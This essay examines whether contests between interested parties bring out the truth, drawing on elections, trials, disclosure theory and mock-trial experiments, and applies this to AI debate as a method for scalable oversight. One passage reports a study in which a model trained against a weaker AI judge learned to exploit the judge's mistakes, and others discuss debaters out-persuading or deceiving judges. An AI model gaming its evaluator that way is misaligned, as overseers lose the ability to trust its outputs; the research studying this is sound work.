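# Does scrutiny between rivals bring out the truth? Evidence from politics, courts and markets, and what it implies for AI debate

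## What would it mean for rivals to bring out the truth?

Adversarial scrutiny means having a party's claims checked by someone who gains if the claims turn out to be wrong. Election campaigns rely on it, and so do trials in which lawyers for two sides argue before a judge or jury. Since 2018, researchers have tried to use the same motive to supervise AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. They proposed a method called AI debate, in which two models argue against each other and a weaker judge picks the winner. Whether this works depends partly on facts about machines and partly on whether a contest between interested parties tends to bring out the truth at all, which people have argued over for centuries.

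Suppose a mayor running for re-election says in a televised debate that burglaries in the city have halved since she took office, when police figures show a fall of a tenth. Her opponent could quote those figures, or he could let the claim pass and talk about housing, where he is ahead. He could also reply falsely that burglaries have gone up, in which case neither candidate would have given viewers the true figure.

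The contest corrects the mayor's claim only if her opponent finds the error and challenges it, and voters then judge the challenge correctly. To find the error, he needs the figures, or staff who know them, and he has about a minute. Even if he finds it, he may keep quiet because the true figure still shows a fall, which flatters the mayor, or because his own party said something similar last year. If he does challenge it, voters hear one politician contradict another. Most of them will never look up the figures, and the mayor's supporters have reason to discount whatever he says.

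The remaining step, anticipating, happens before anyone speaks. If the mayor expects her opponent to find the error and the voters to believe him, she has a reason to say "a tenth" in the first place.

Falsehoods can often survive even when each step is fairly reliable. As a rough illustration, suppose finding, challenging and judging each go right four times in five, independently of one another. The falsehood is then corrected only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51% of the time. Call that chance p, let G be what the mayor gains from a false claim that stands, and let L be what she loses when her opponent exposes it. She gains on average by lying whenever (1 − p)G > pL, or p < G/(G + L). If G and L are equal, the threshold is 50%, so a 51% chance of correction barely deters her. If L is only half of G, p has to exceed two thirds to deter her.

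In practice, the steps are not independent. An opponent who expects voters to ignore a challenge will not bother to make one, and an opponent who does not plan to challenge has little reason to look for false claims, so poor judging weakens the earlier steps too. Judges must also recognize when a challenged claim is true, because a rival gains by discrediting true claims as well as false ones. A public that believed every accusation would be no better at telling true claims from false ones than a public that believed none.

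### The old claim and the old doubt

John Milton's *Areopagitica* (1644), which argued against licensing the press, asked who "ever knew Truth put to the worse in a free and open encounter". John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gave an argument for that confidence. Mill thought that ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot, unaided, judge a matter that is not self-evident. But they can correct their mistakes through experience and discussion, and they need discussion because few facts are clear without interpretation. He concluded that a person may act on a belief with confidence only if others have had every opportunity to refute it and have failed, and that even the best-supported beliefs have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded".

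This argument is mainly about why nobody should stop the mayor's opponent from speaking, and much less about whether he will want to. It also depends heavily on the audience, as Mill knew. Later in *On Liberty*, he conceded that free discussion often makes partisans worse, because they reject a truth all the more violently when their opponents proclaim it. He thought the benefit goes to the "calmer and more disinterested bystander", and only if every side has an advocate who can get a hearing. So the classic statement of the claim already has conditions. The mayor's audience may contain few such bystanders, and "a tenth" may have no advocate.

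Adversarial trials supply the motive that Mill took for granted, since each lawyer has a client who wants the flaws in the other side's case exposed. In *Herring v. New York* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court called it the "very premise" of adversarial criminal justice that partisan advocacy on both sides best serves to convict the guilty and free the innocent. The Court struck down a New York law that let a judge sitting without a jury reach a verdict without hearing closing arguments. The majority reasoned that closing arguments will sometimes correct a premature misjudgment, and that a judge cannot tell which cases those are until the lawyers have spoken. This is a good reason to hear closing arguments, but it does not establish how often partisan advocacy leads to the right verdict.

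A month before that decision, a federal trial judge in New York had published a lecture doubting the premise. Frankel (1975), in *The Search for Truth*, pointed out that advocates owe loyalty to their clients, and that at any given time a good share of the lawyers in court can't win if the truth comes out. Frankel agreed that skilled questioning exposes liars, but it can also make an honest witness look unreliable. Courts also don't usually learn what the parties have decided to leave out, because they wait for the parties to bring them evidence. On this view, the contest sometimes produces the truth as a by-product, when the truth suits one of the parties. Frankel acknowledged that these views came from nine years on the bench, reading, and conversations with other judges. That experience made him well placed to judge, but neither the lecture nor the Court's opinion measures how often trials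 get the facts wrong.

### AI debate

AI debate addresses the problem of scalable oversight, which is how to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. Developers shape their models' behaviour largely by having people or other models rate the outputs, then training the model to produce outputs that rate well. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes where this method fails. For some tasks, such as labelling a picture, a person can demonstrate what to do. For others, such as making a robot do a backflip, the person cannot do the task but can recognise success. For still others, the person cannot grade the result either, because the behaviour is too hard to follow or the answer contains a flaw too subtle to notice, so training on ratings rewards whatever looks right.

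One could train an AI system to point out flaws in answers. But a person may be unable to tell whether an alleged flaw is real, so somebody must look for flaws in the criticism, then in the reply to it, and so on. Irving and colleagues proposed turning this regress into a zero-sum game between two models. Both see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The model learns by repeatedly playing against a copy of itself, much as programs have learned chess and Go.

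Irving and colleagues gave the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One model answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, something the judge had not considered. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. This goes on until one debater sees that nothing further will change the judge's mind. The judge hears only the line of dispute that both sides took to be decisive, not a survey of beaches, prices and weather. Irving and colleagues compared this to Go, where a beginner who cannot evaluate a professional's move can still see who won by counting the score at the end.

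The case for debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) depends on its central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper supports this with a mathematical analogy for idealised players and says that whether it holds in any given setting is an empirical question. Another early paper, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), restated the assumption as that it is easier for a model to tell the truth than to lie. The original wording is more useful because it draws attention to the rival's task, and even a lie that is very easy to invent can lose if refuting it is easier still.

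The design has clear advantages over the mayor's case. The rival is as capable as the speaker, which should help it find errors. It has no housing policy to turn to instead, and because only one side can win, it has a strong reason to challenge an error that would decide the game. Training is supposed to teach the speaker to expect to be caught, because a model that keeps losing when it lies should learn to stop. The remaining difficulty is judging, which falls to the least capable participant. Irving and colleagues worried about a judge who already believes a debater's false opening statement. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* raised the further question of whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

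Irving and colleagues considered legal argument a useful analogy for debate between machines, because experts in court explain things to jurors who lack their knowledge. They thought that learning when legal arguments reach the truth would help in designing these debates. They also noted that, unlike a defence lawyer, who has to defend the client, a model in their game chooses its own answer, and both models may choose the same one.

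### Compared with what?

In this literature, a judge is whoever decides between the parties, whether a person (the voter, in the mayor's case) or a weaker AI model. Some versions of AI debate replace one of the two advocates with a critic, a model that assesses whether the other's answer is right. Many tests use hidden evidence, a source that the debaters can read but the judge cannot. Irving and colleagues introduced this device because in 2018 they had few systems that could out-think a person, so they used debaters who knew more than the judge as a substitute for debaters who could think better.

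Their first experiment did so with images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one of them had to argue for a wrong digit. They took turns revealing single pixels, six in all, to a judge, which was a small image classifier. The judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time after a debate. The experiment did not include a helper who chose the six most informative pixels to help the judge answer correctly. Such a helper might have done better than the debate.

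The most lenient way to test whether rivals bring out the truth is to compare a judge who hears them with a judge who has no adviser. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true, before and after showing them a debate between two AI models on the point. Accuracy rose from 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, to 57.6%.

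A harder comparison is with a judge who has one adviser and hears no opposition. Researchers call this consultancy. A single model argues for one answer, and in the usual version the judge can question it, much as people do when they consult a chatbot. In the study by Carro and colleagues, accuracy changed little with consultancy, from 51.25% before to 48.75% after. But experimenters commonly assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and a real adviser may be right far more often. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) specifies this 50% condition when it reports that judges do worse under consultancy than under debate.

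Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) argue in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that forcing a model to defend an answer it would not endorse makes consultancy artificially weak. They let the consultant argue for its own answer, and they showed the judge everything the debaters saw. The second change matters because debate's advantage in tests that hide the source from the judge tends to shrink once the judge can read it. This suggests that part of the advantage comes from debaters quoting the source rather than from better checking of arguments. Under these stricter conditions, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five model pairings they tested and made no difference in the other two.

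Rivalry can also be compared with investigation by someone who has no stake in the outcome. In France and Italy, the court itself takes an active part in investigating the facts. Frankel pressed this comparison on American lawyers, observing that people who search for facts in history or medicine do not organise their work like a trial. A contest between rivals can bring out more of the truth than hearing from no one, or from only one interested party, and still bring out less than an honest inquiry, where one is available.

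AI offers no simple counterpart, since an overseer who could assume a model was neutral would already have solved much of the problem. The closest is a cooperative protocol. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement step by step towards a consensus. Cooperation did better by 6.3 points on average with the weakest judge, while debate did better by 3.7 and 2.8 points with two stronger judges. These figures come from a single pair of advising models, so the exact point at which debate overtakes cooperation means little. But the pattern is a problem for debate, which is meant to help judges who are much weaker than the debaters.

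### What counts as success

People who say that rivals bring out the truth may mean that the judge reaches a correct verdict, that the judge ends up better informed, or that the speakers become more honest. One of these can easily happen without the others. Suppose the mayor's opponent quotes the police figures, and a viewer who has always disliked the mayor concludes that she was lying. The verdict is correct, but the viewer has learned nothing and would have reached it even if she had told the truth. Another viewer is better informed, because he still remembers the figures a week later, but he thinks the opponent lost the exchange.

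Mill argued that even a wholly true opinion turns into a kind of prejudice if nobody contests it, because people forget the grounds for it. A judge in AI debate needs less understanding than Mill wanted people to have. The beginner who counts the score in Go gets the verdict right without understanding a single move, and Irving and colleagues see that as a strength of the method. Carro and colleagues tested something closer to Mill's concern by asking some participants, after the debate, about a different point on the same general topic. Accuracy went from 50.56% to 58.43%, which the paper describes as a transferable benefit. But the reported p-value is 1.0, so the result gives no real evidence that people had learned anything they could use elsewhere.

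The ultimate aim of AI debate is to make the speakers more honest. Nobody has to run the debate after training. The model just gives its opening answer, and the hope is that training it to expect a challenge has made that answer honest. An experiment that assigns one debater to lie and counts how often the judge catches it cannot measure this directly. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) comes closer. It trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI judge assigning rewards. The model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes when there was no critic, but the judge's performance held up throughout training when a critic argued against the model. The experiment could check only whether answers were correct, which is related to honesty but not the same, since a model can be sincerely wrong.

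This kind of honesty is even harder to observe among people. If the candidates in a campaign almost never correct each other, fear of correction may be keeping them accurate, or nobody may be bothering to check. We couldn't tell which by counting rebuttals.

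## When should competition between interested parties reveal the facts, in theory?

Since about 1980, economists have used simple models of persuasion to study when the prospect of correction can keep speakers accurate without anyone actually correcting them. In these models, parties who know a fact try to influence someone who does not. In the basic versions, a party may prove the fact, say something vague but true, or stay silent, but it may not lie. Parties who never lie can still mislead people by leaving things out, and it's easier to see how competition affects this before allowing lies again.

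### One party and a sceptical judge

Suppose a salesman with no rival knows the quality of his product, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. He can prove the quality at no cost, and he wants the buyer to think it is as high as possible. If the buyer assumed that a silent salesman had an average product, a 5, every salesman with a better one would prove it. Only those with products below 5 would then stay silent, so the buyer should expect a 2.5 when she hears nothing. Salesmen with products between 2.5 and 5 would now prove their quality too, and so on down the scale. In the end, only a salesman with a 0 has nothing to gain by speaking, so the buyer learns the quality in every case. Economists call this unravelling.

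Sanford Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gave the argument in general form. In Milgrom's model, a salesman on commission has several pieces of data about a product, which he may report as precisely or as vaguely as he likes, provided that what he says is true. He can always disclose everything, so he never gives a report that makes the buyer think less of the product than the full data would. The buyer therefore never underestimates the product. She also knows how salesmen behave, so she does not overestimate it on average. Because her estimates are never too low and are not too high on average, they must always be right.

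Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". If the salesman says his product meets or exceeds some standard, she concludes that it only just meets that standard.

The result fails without this scepticism. A naive buyer who keeps assuming the quality is 5 when the salesman says nothing will learn the truth only about products better than 5. In the other half of cases she overestimates the quality, by 2.5 points on average. To be sceptical, the buyer also has to know that the salesman has the data and which way he would like to push her. Experiments can test whether real people interpret silence sceptically.

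Milgrom also describes a possible outcome in which the buyer ignores everything the salesman says, so he tells her nothing useful. Neither can do better by changing strategy while the other's stays the same. Milgrom sets this outcome aside because a buyer would not really ignore precise information that bears on her purchase. That assumption is reasonable for a shopper, but less obviously right for a voter listening to a politician she strongly dislikes.

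### Two parties with opposed interests

Milgrom and Roberts (1985) asked in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* how far competition can make up for a less sophisticated judge. Suppose a judge is estimating a number that lies between 0 and 10. One party wants the estimate to be high, the other wants it to be low, and either can prove the true number.

Suppose the true figure is 7. If the judge would otherwise believe 5, the party that wants a high estimate gains by proving it is 7. If she would otherwise believe 9, the party that wants a low estimate gains by proving it. So her estimate must settle at 7, however foolish her first guess. She only has to recognise a proof, and does not need to think about the parties' motives or work out what their silence means.

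Milgrom and Roberts's general conclusions are more guarded than this example suggests. A judge who is sophisticated and well informed about the issue and the parties' preferences may not need competition. For a judge who is unsophisticated or badly informed, competition is generally not enough, but she can manage with less sophistication and less prior knowledge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. As the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica restate it, the underlying condition is that some party wants the truth known, whatever it is. Adding parties doesn't by itself meet this condition. Ten firms that sell the same hazardous product are no more likely than one to reveal the hazard if none of them gains by doing so.

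*Mystifying but Not Misleading* (Janssen and Teteryatnikova, 2016) applies similar reasoning to elections. Two parties each have an intended policy, which is a point on a line from 0 on the left to 1 on the right. Both parties know both policies, but voters don't. The parties' statements may be vague, but they must contain what the paper calls a "grain of truth", meaning they can't rule out the party's real position. Each party wants the largest possible share of the vote.

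If the parties may talk about each other, either one can reveal both policies and so secure the share of the vote it would get from fully informed voters. The two shares always add up to one, so neither party can get more than this without pushing the other below what it could have secured. The shares are therefore the same as they would be under full information. For almost every pair of policies, each voter also chooses as she would if fully informed. The exceptions are pairs that are identical or exactly the same distance from the centre.

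Voters may still not find out what the policies are, even when they know enough to vote correctly. Suppose they learn only which party is further left and that the two policies average 0.4. The parties might be at 0.3 and 0.5, or at 0.2 and 0.6. In both cases, anyone to the left of 0.4 is closer to the left-hand party and should vote for it.

When parties may speak only about themselves, both may stay vague, and voters may then choose wrongly. A party that discloses its own moderate policy cannot show that its rival's is more extreme. Voters might even suspect that it disclosed because it knows the rival is more moderate still, and then it would have done better to keep quiet. Janssen and Teteryatnikova show only that voters could choose wrongly under these assumptions, not that they will. Full disclosure is also possible, and it's not obvious why voters should treat frankness as a bad sign.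 Letting parties talk about their rivals rules out the wrong choices. An earlier version of the work, *On the Positive Role of Negative Political Campaigning* (Janssen and Teteryatnikova, 2015), presented this result as a point in favour of negative campaigning.

### What goes wrong when the assumptions fail

The mayor's opponent may not have the police figures. Milgrom's model assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, and Milgrom suggested dropping this assumption by letting the amount of data vary in a way the buyer cannot verify. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) models a company manager who may or may not have information, and who cannot prove it when he has none. Silence is then ambiguous, so managers with bad news can stay silent and pass for managers with no news.

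In the salesman example, suppose he has proof of the quality four times in five. Let t be the quality that the buyer expects when he is silent. If he has proof, he shows it when the quality is above t and stays silent when it is below, so t must be the average quality across all the cases in which he is silent. These cases include salesmen without proof, whose products average 5, and salesmen concealing products worth less than t, which average t/2. Solving for t gives about 3.1. The buyer learns the true quality only 55% of the time, even though she reasons perfectly.

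A rival helps here. Suppose two opposed parties each have proof of the true figure 80% of the time, and the judge estimates it at 5 when both are silent. The party that the truth favours will reveal it whenever it has proof, so the truth comes out 80% of the time. But the proof must be held by a party that gains from revealing it. If the figure is 8 and only the party that wants a low estimate can prove it, that party will say nothing and the judge will go on believing 5. *Strategic Argumentation*, which models persuasion by selective disclosure, gives everyday examples of this sort of omission, such as a lobbyist who hides an unfavourable analysis.

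Proof can also take money, time or attention. Suppose a party will prove the figure only if doing so moves the judge's estimate more than one point in its favour. If the judge would otherwise believe 5, one party will prove only figures above 6 and the other only figures below 4. Figures between 4 and 6, a fifth of cases, stay hidden, though the judge's estimate is never off by more than a point. A single salesman facing a sceptical buyer would also conceal a fifth of cases, those below 2. So when proof takes money or effort, a rival need not make a sceptical judge better informed. A rival does help a naive judge, who would learn nothing about figures below 6 from a single party that wanted a high estimate.

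*Misinformation* (Li and Li, 2013) models candidates who pay to give voters more accurate information about themselves or their rival. When both candidates campaign, each provides less accurate information than a candidate campaigning alone would, because the two campaigns partly substitute for each other. Voters may still be no worse informed overall, because they hear two campaigns. Li and Li also find that banning negative campaigns cannot help the candidate with the bigger advantage in qualifications, and can hurt that candidate if the rival's weakness is easier to show than the candidate's own strength.

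Competition reveals far less when the parties cannot prove anything. If the two parties can make any claims they like about the figure between 0 and 10, they have the same claims to choose from and the same aims whether the truth is 2 or 8. Each can therefore do equally well in either case, and a judge who understands this learns nothing from listening to them. Janssen and Teteryatnikova reach a similar conclusion about elections without the grain of truth. Many outcomes become possible, including one in which neither party says anything informative and voters often choose the wrong party.

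They defend the assumption by arguing that politicians may have too much to lose from lying. The 2015 version cites studies from several countries which found that parties keep most of their election promises. That evidence concerns what parties say about their own plans, but the theorem also requires some truth in what they say about their opponents.

Some claims fall between the provable and the unprovable. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* considers evidence whose cost depends on how the party behaved. If a convincing safety record costs a careful company less to assemble than it costs a careless company, a court that rewards such records gives companies a reason to be careful, even if a careless company could fake one. On this account, deterrence does not directly depend on finding the truth. The same could hold for a debate in which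 true claims are easier to defend than false ones. Theorems about AI debate deal with another intermediate case, in which the judge can check a small step of an argument but not the whole.

Some facts may hurt both parties. Suppose that a figure above 9 would lead to an inquiry that neither of them wants. If the truth is 9.5, both keep quiet, and a naive judge goes on believing 5, which is a much larger error than the one caused by the cost of proof. A sceptical judge would realise that one of the parties would have proved almost any lower figure, so their silence suggests a figure above 9. The judge therefore needs to be sceptical when both parties want to hide the same facts, though she didn't need to be when their interests were fully opposed. Milgrom and Roberts likewise concluded that in some settings neither competition nor sophisticated scepticism is enough without the other. The mayor's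 opponent would have a similar reason to keep quiet if his own party made the same false claim last year.

Finally, a proof can correct only the people who hear it. Grossman and Helpman (2023), in *Electoral competition with fake news*, modelled an election in which some voters know the facts while the others get their news from a source aligned with one party, more often the party they already prefer. For example, the facts might be the costs of absorbing immigrants, and the policy how many to admit. The misinformed voters believe what they hear and don't hear the other party, so each party does best by giving its own listeners an extreme account of the costs.

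If the parties can lie about everything, including their own plans, both adopt the policy that is best given the true costs. They can tell their misinformed listeners whatever those listeners want to hear, so the actual policy matters only for winning informed voters. If a party has to be honest about its own plans but can still lie about the costs and about its rival, it shifts its plans towards the false account it has given, because its listeners will judge the plans by that account. Requiring parties to be honest about their plans therefore makes the policy worse.

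Grossman and Helpman find that the parties can also tell opposite stories when a middling share of voters is misinformed. If almost all voters are informed, or almost all are misinformed, both parties court the larger group. They acknowledge that unquestioning belief is an extreme assumption. It also means that we cannot use the model to estimate how often a rival's correction would succeed if people heard it. But the model does show why a party might never face a penalty for a claim that its opponent could easily disprove.

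### Why someone might still choose advocates

So far, whether a party has evidence has been a matter of chance. In practice someone has to look for it, and whoever designs the procedure can choose who does. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason for choosing people who each argue for one side. In its model, a decision-maker cannot observe how hard her investigators work and can base their pay only on her final decision.

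Suppose the decision-maker can approve plan A, approve plan B, or leave things as they are. Evidence for A cancels evidence for B, so she approves a plan only if she sees evidence for that plan alone. Each search has a 40% chance of success. Suppose also that a single neutral investigator earns a bonus whenever she approves a plan. If he searches on one side, he has a 40% chance of the bonus. If he searches on both, his chance is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%. The second search adds only eight percentage points because it often turns up evidence that cancels what he already had. If each search succeeded 60% of the time, the second search would lower his chance from 60% to 48%. Paying him when she leaves things as they are would be worse, since he could earn that money by doing nothing.

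Now suppose each plan has its own advocate, who earns a bonus if her plan wins. The advocate for A can win only if she searches. She then wins when she finds something and the other advocate does not, which happens 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. The same bonus therefore gives her three times as much reason to search as the neutral investigator had to make his second search.

This argument depends on the restriction on pay. If the decision-maker could reward a neutral investigator directly for evidence, she might not need advocates. *Partisan Advocates* allows such contracts and still finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents, especially when each argues for a side. Palumbo (2000) argues in *Decision Rules and Optimal Delegation of Information Acquisition* that a decision-maker with wide discretion needs the interested parties to gather the information. But an advocate who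 works hard to find evidence still has reason to hide what hurts her side, so the other advocate must be able to find that evidence too.

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, made a comparison similar to Frankel's, between an arbitrator who hears two opposed parties and one who investigates for herself. Even if the arbitrator is as well informed on average as the parties, she does better by hearing them, because she can place the burden of proof on the party more likely to have evidence and draw a conclusion if that party shows none.

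Suppose a worker and an employer dispute whether a machine was safe, and each is equally likely to be right before any evidence is shown. The employer has proof of the true answer 90% of the time and the worker has it 50% of the time, independently of each other. If both are silent, the arbitrator should find for the worker, because an employer in the right could probably have proved it. She then errs only when the employer is right but has no proof, which is 5% of all cases. If she instead investigated the dispute herself, found proof 70% of the time (the average of the two parties' rates) and otherwise guessed, she would err in 15% of cases.

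In this example, the contest has an advantage only because the arbitrator knows which party is better informed. If she wrongly puts the burden on the worker, she errs in 25% of cases and would have done better to investigate. Frankel could also reply that the comparison assumes an investigating arbitrator is only as well informed as the parties are on average. A good public investigator may have search powers that neither party has. So Shin's result gives a reason to listen to interested parties, but it doesn't show that contests work better than inquiries in practice.

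### How the rule for picking a winner matters

Judges often cannot take in everything the parties could prove. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only a few of a salesman's many pieces of data. The salesman shows her the most favourable ones. She knows this and assumes that the rest are no better than the worst she has seen, but she still does not learn everything that matters. With two parties, the judge can also choose which arguments win.

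*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) analyses a question with five equally important considerations. Each favours one side or the other, and the right answer is the side with at least three. Both debaters know all five, but the listener has time to check only two. If one debater presents two considerations, even the best rule for deciding whether he has made his case gives the wrong answer in four of the 32 possible combinations. If one debater presents a consideration and the other replies with another, the best rule gives the wrong answer in three.

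The rule that achieves this looks arbitrary. If the first debater cites consideration 1, the second wins only by replying with consideration 2. Considerations 3, 4 and 5 matter just as much to the right answer, but the listener does not accept them as replies. Such restrictions help because the listener can learn about considerations she has no time to check. If the second debater fails to reply with consideration 2, the listener learns that it also favours the first debater. She would lose this information if she chose the debater with the better-sounding point.

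Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, took the idea much further. Their example is a politician who wants to know whether past increases in minimum wages usually went with higher or lower productivity. She has time to check eight cases, so she asks two economists with opposite views for four each. One has 32 supporting cases and the other has only 8, but she doesn't know which is which. Both can easily supply four good examples, so she can't learn from them which side has more support.

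However, the economist with 32 cases can assemble 35,960 different sets of four, while the other can assemble only 70. The politician can use this by picking about one in every 220 sets at random and announcing beforehand that she will favour them. The better-supported economist will then have around 160 favoured sets to choose from, and the other will usually have none. In case both have one, the politician also tosses a coin in advance for every pairing of sets and publishes which set would win. The better-supported economist has so many favoured sets that at least one will almost always beat anything the other can offer. Heckett and Conitzer calculate that the politician will choose the right economist at least 99.99% of the time.

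That calculation requires each economist to know which cases the other can use. If they don't, the politician can publish a random ranking of all possible arguments and choose whoever offers the higher-ranked one. This method is less reliable, because the wrong side sometimes holds the higher-ranked argument. When the right side has 10,000 possible arguments and the wrong side has 100, the wrong side wins one in 101 debates.

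To apply these rules, the judge must check every example, know in advance which situations could arise, and stick to a rule that will sometimes look absurd. For the minimum-wage case, a full table of outcomes would have about 65 million rows and as many columns. Heckett and Conitzer also prove that deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete, which is strong reason to think no efficient method will work for every case. More importantly, the rules identify the side with more arguments that survive checking. If the false side has as many of these as the true side, ranking them at random is no better than tossing a coin. So the method relies on the true side having more good arguments available, which may hold for some subjects and not others.

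### Conditions that evidence can test

The theorems give reason to expect rivals to reveal a fact under the following conditions, which researchers can compare with what happens in courts, campaigns and experiments.

1. The party that the truth favours has the evidence, or can get it and present it for less than it stands to gain. Rivals should then usually be able to refute the false claims that hurt them.
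2. Every fact that matters helps at least one party. If so, rivals should let few errors pass that they could refute. If not, the errors they let pass should mostly be ones whose exposure would hurt them too.
3. The judge can tell proof from assertion, so true challenges persuade her more often than false ones.
4. The people who heard the claim also hear the challenge, and they change their minds even when the claim came from their own side.
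5. Where no party gains by speaking, or the judge cannot rely on a rival to speak, she treats silence as a bad sign.
6. The parties can predict how the judge will decide, and her way of deciding favours the side with better evidence. False claims should then become rarer when a capable rival is present, even if the rival seldom has to challenge one.

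## Do opposing sides find facts better in courtrooms and laboratories?

Researchers struggle to measure how often real trials get the facts right, because they rarely have an independent record to compare the verdict with. Experimenters avoid this problem by inventing the case or setting a question with a known answer. They can then see which facts each side found, which ones it disclosed, and sometimes whether the judge decided correctly. But most of their participants are students playing for small sums, who may not behave like lawyers with a client facing prison.

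### Who looks harder for evidence

In the early 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran experiments at the University of North Carolina on the claims lawyers make in favor of adversarial trials. Two early experiments examined whether hearing opposed advocates counteracts a judge's bias, and whether the order in which the advocates speak creates new bias. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, then examined the claim that partisan lawyers are the best way to get all the relevant facts before a court.

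In one experiment, 104 first-year law students acted as lawyers in a case about whether a stabbing was self-defence. The students bought facts with points, each fact costing more than the last, and then chose which facts to send to the judge. Half of the students were partisans, who were told to advance one party's interests and whose pay depended partly on the verdict. The other half were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and their pay did not depend on the verdict. The experimenters also controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student found favoured his or her side.

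Partisans searched harder than neutral students only when the facts were against them. When a quarter of the facts favoured their side, partisans bought an average of about 26 facts, compared with about 20 for neutral students in the same position. When the facts were balanced or favourable, the two groups did not differ significantly. Dewatripont and Tirole's argument for advocates assumes that investigators will not work without the right payment, but these neutral students worked about as hard as the partisans in most conditions just because someone had asked them to be fair. A request may be less effective in a long and tedious investigation than in a short experiment.

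The extra effort made the weaker side's case look stronger to the judge than it was. When a quarter of the facts favoured one party, that party's partisan bought 27.5 facts on average when facing another partisan, and about 7 of those would have been favourable. The partisan on the stronger side bought 17, of which about 13 would have been favourable. Partisans sent the judge almost nothing that hurt their own side, so she would have seen about 7 facts for one party and 13 for the other, or 35% against 65%. Lind and colleagues measured about 36% against 64%. Pairs of neutral students passed on the original 25% and 75% almost unchanged.

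Lind and colleagues thought this bias towards the weaker side could be useful. The first facts to turn up may misrepresent the evidence as a whole, and extra searching by the side they hurt helps to offset this. But if the early facts are representative, the judge gets too favourable an impression of the weaker case. A judge who understood how partisans search could allow for this, much as Milgrom's sceptical buyer allows for what a salesman leaves out. The experiment ended before any verdict, so it didn't test whether real judges would do so.

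It also gives little support to the idea that a contest brings out more facts. Every combination of lawyers gave the judge between 18 and 20 different facts on average, with no reliable difference between combinations. The judge heard the least balanced evidence when a partisan lawyer faced a neutral one. Evenly divided evidence then reached the judge as 60% to 40% in the partisan's favour, and the tilt was about as large when the facts were uneven. So if one side is going to be partisan, there is a good case for letting the other be partisan too.

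### When only one side knows

The students in that experiment could all buy from the same stock of facts. In many real disputes, only one party has the most damaging fact. *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek, 2000) tested how well two kinds of mock trial revealed such a fact. The parties ran the questioning in one kind, and the judge ran it in the other.

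The judge-led procedure revealed more when one party held the damaging fact and the other had no hint of it, but the adversarial procedure revealed more when the other party had a clue. This makes sense because an opponent's strong motive to expose the fact is of little use if he doesn't know there is anything to ask about, while a judge who routinely questions everyone may come across it anyway. Once the opponent has a clue, he knows what to ask about and has more reason than the judge to keep asking.

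The experiment therefore doesn't show that either system is better in general. It supports the view that a contest brings out the truth only if the party helped by the truth has the evidence or can get it. It also suggests that a procedure can improve a contest by giving the opponent a starting point.

Courts help opposing sides find facts by making them disclose evidence. Before an American civil trial, each side can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony from the other, and the court can punish a party that refuses. Under the federal rules, a party must disclose the evidence it may use to support its own case without being asked, but it generally has to hand over damaging documents only if the other side requests them. Requests can be broad, so the other side doesn't need to know exactly what it is looking for, but it does need the time and money to read what it receives.

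Since *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), American prosecutors have had a constitutional duty to give the defence important evidence that favours it. However, the prosecutor usually decides which evidence this covers, and a defence lawyer who doesn't know a document exists cannot complain that it is missing. Compulsory disclosure helps prevent strategic silence, but somebody still has to notice when a party breaks the rule.

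### Experts who work for one side

Even when both sides have the same evidence, each may hire an expert to interpret it. Experts in real cases tend to favour the side that hired them, but this doesn't show that being hired changes their opinions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* notes that lawyers seek out experts who they have reason to think will support them. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to assign experts to sides at random.

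In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 practising forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score offenders on two common tests used to assess the risk of reoffending. The experts had attended a two-day training workshop and met a real lawyer before they began. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence, but all received the same four files.

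Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, that gap would put about four in five prosecution experts above the average defence expert for the same offender. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports that not every expert showed the bias. The experts were not lying, either. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, Murrie and Boccaccini later sent participants their scores to compare with the others', and even this did not persuade the participants that they were vulnerable to bias.

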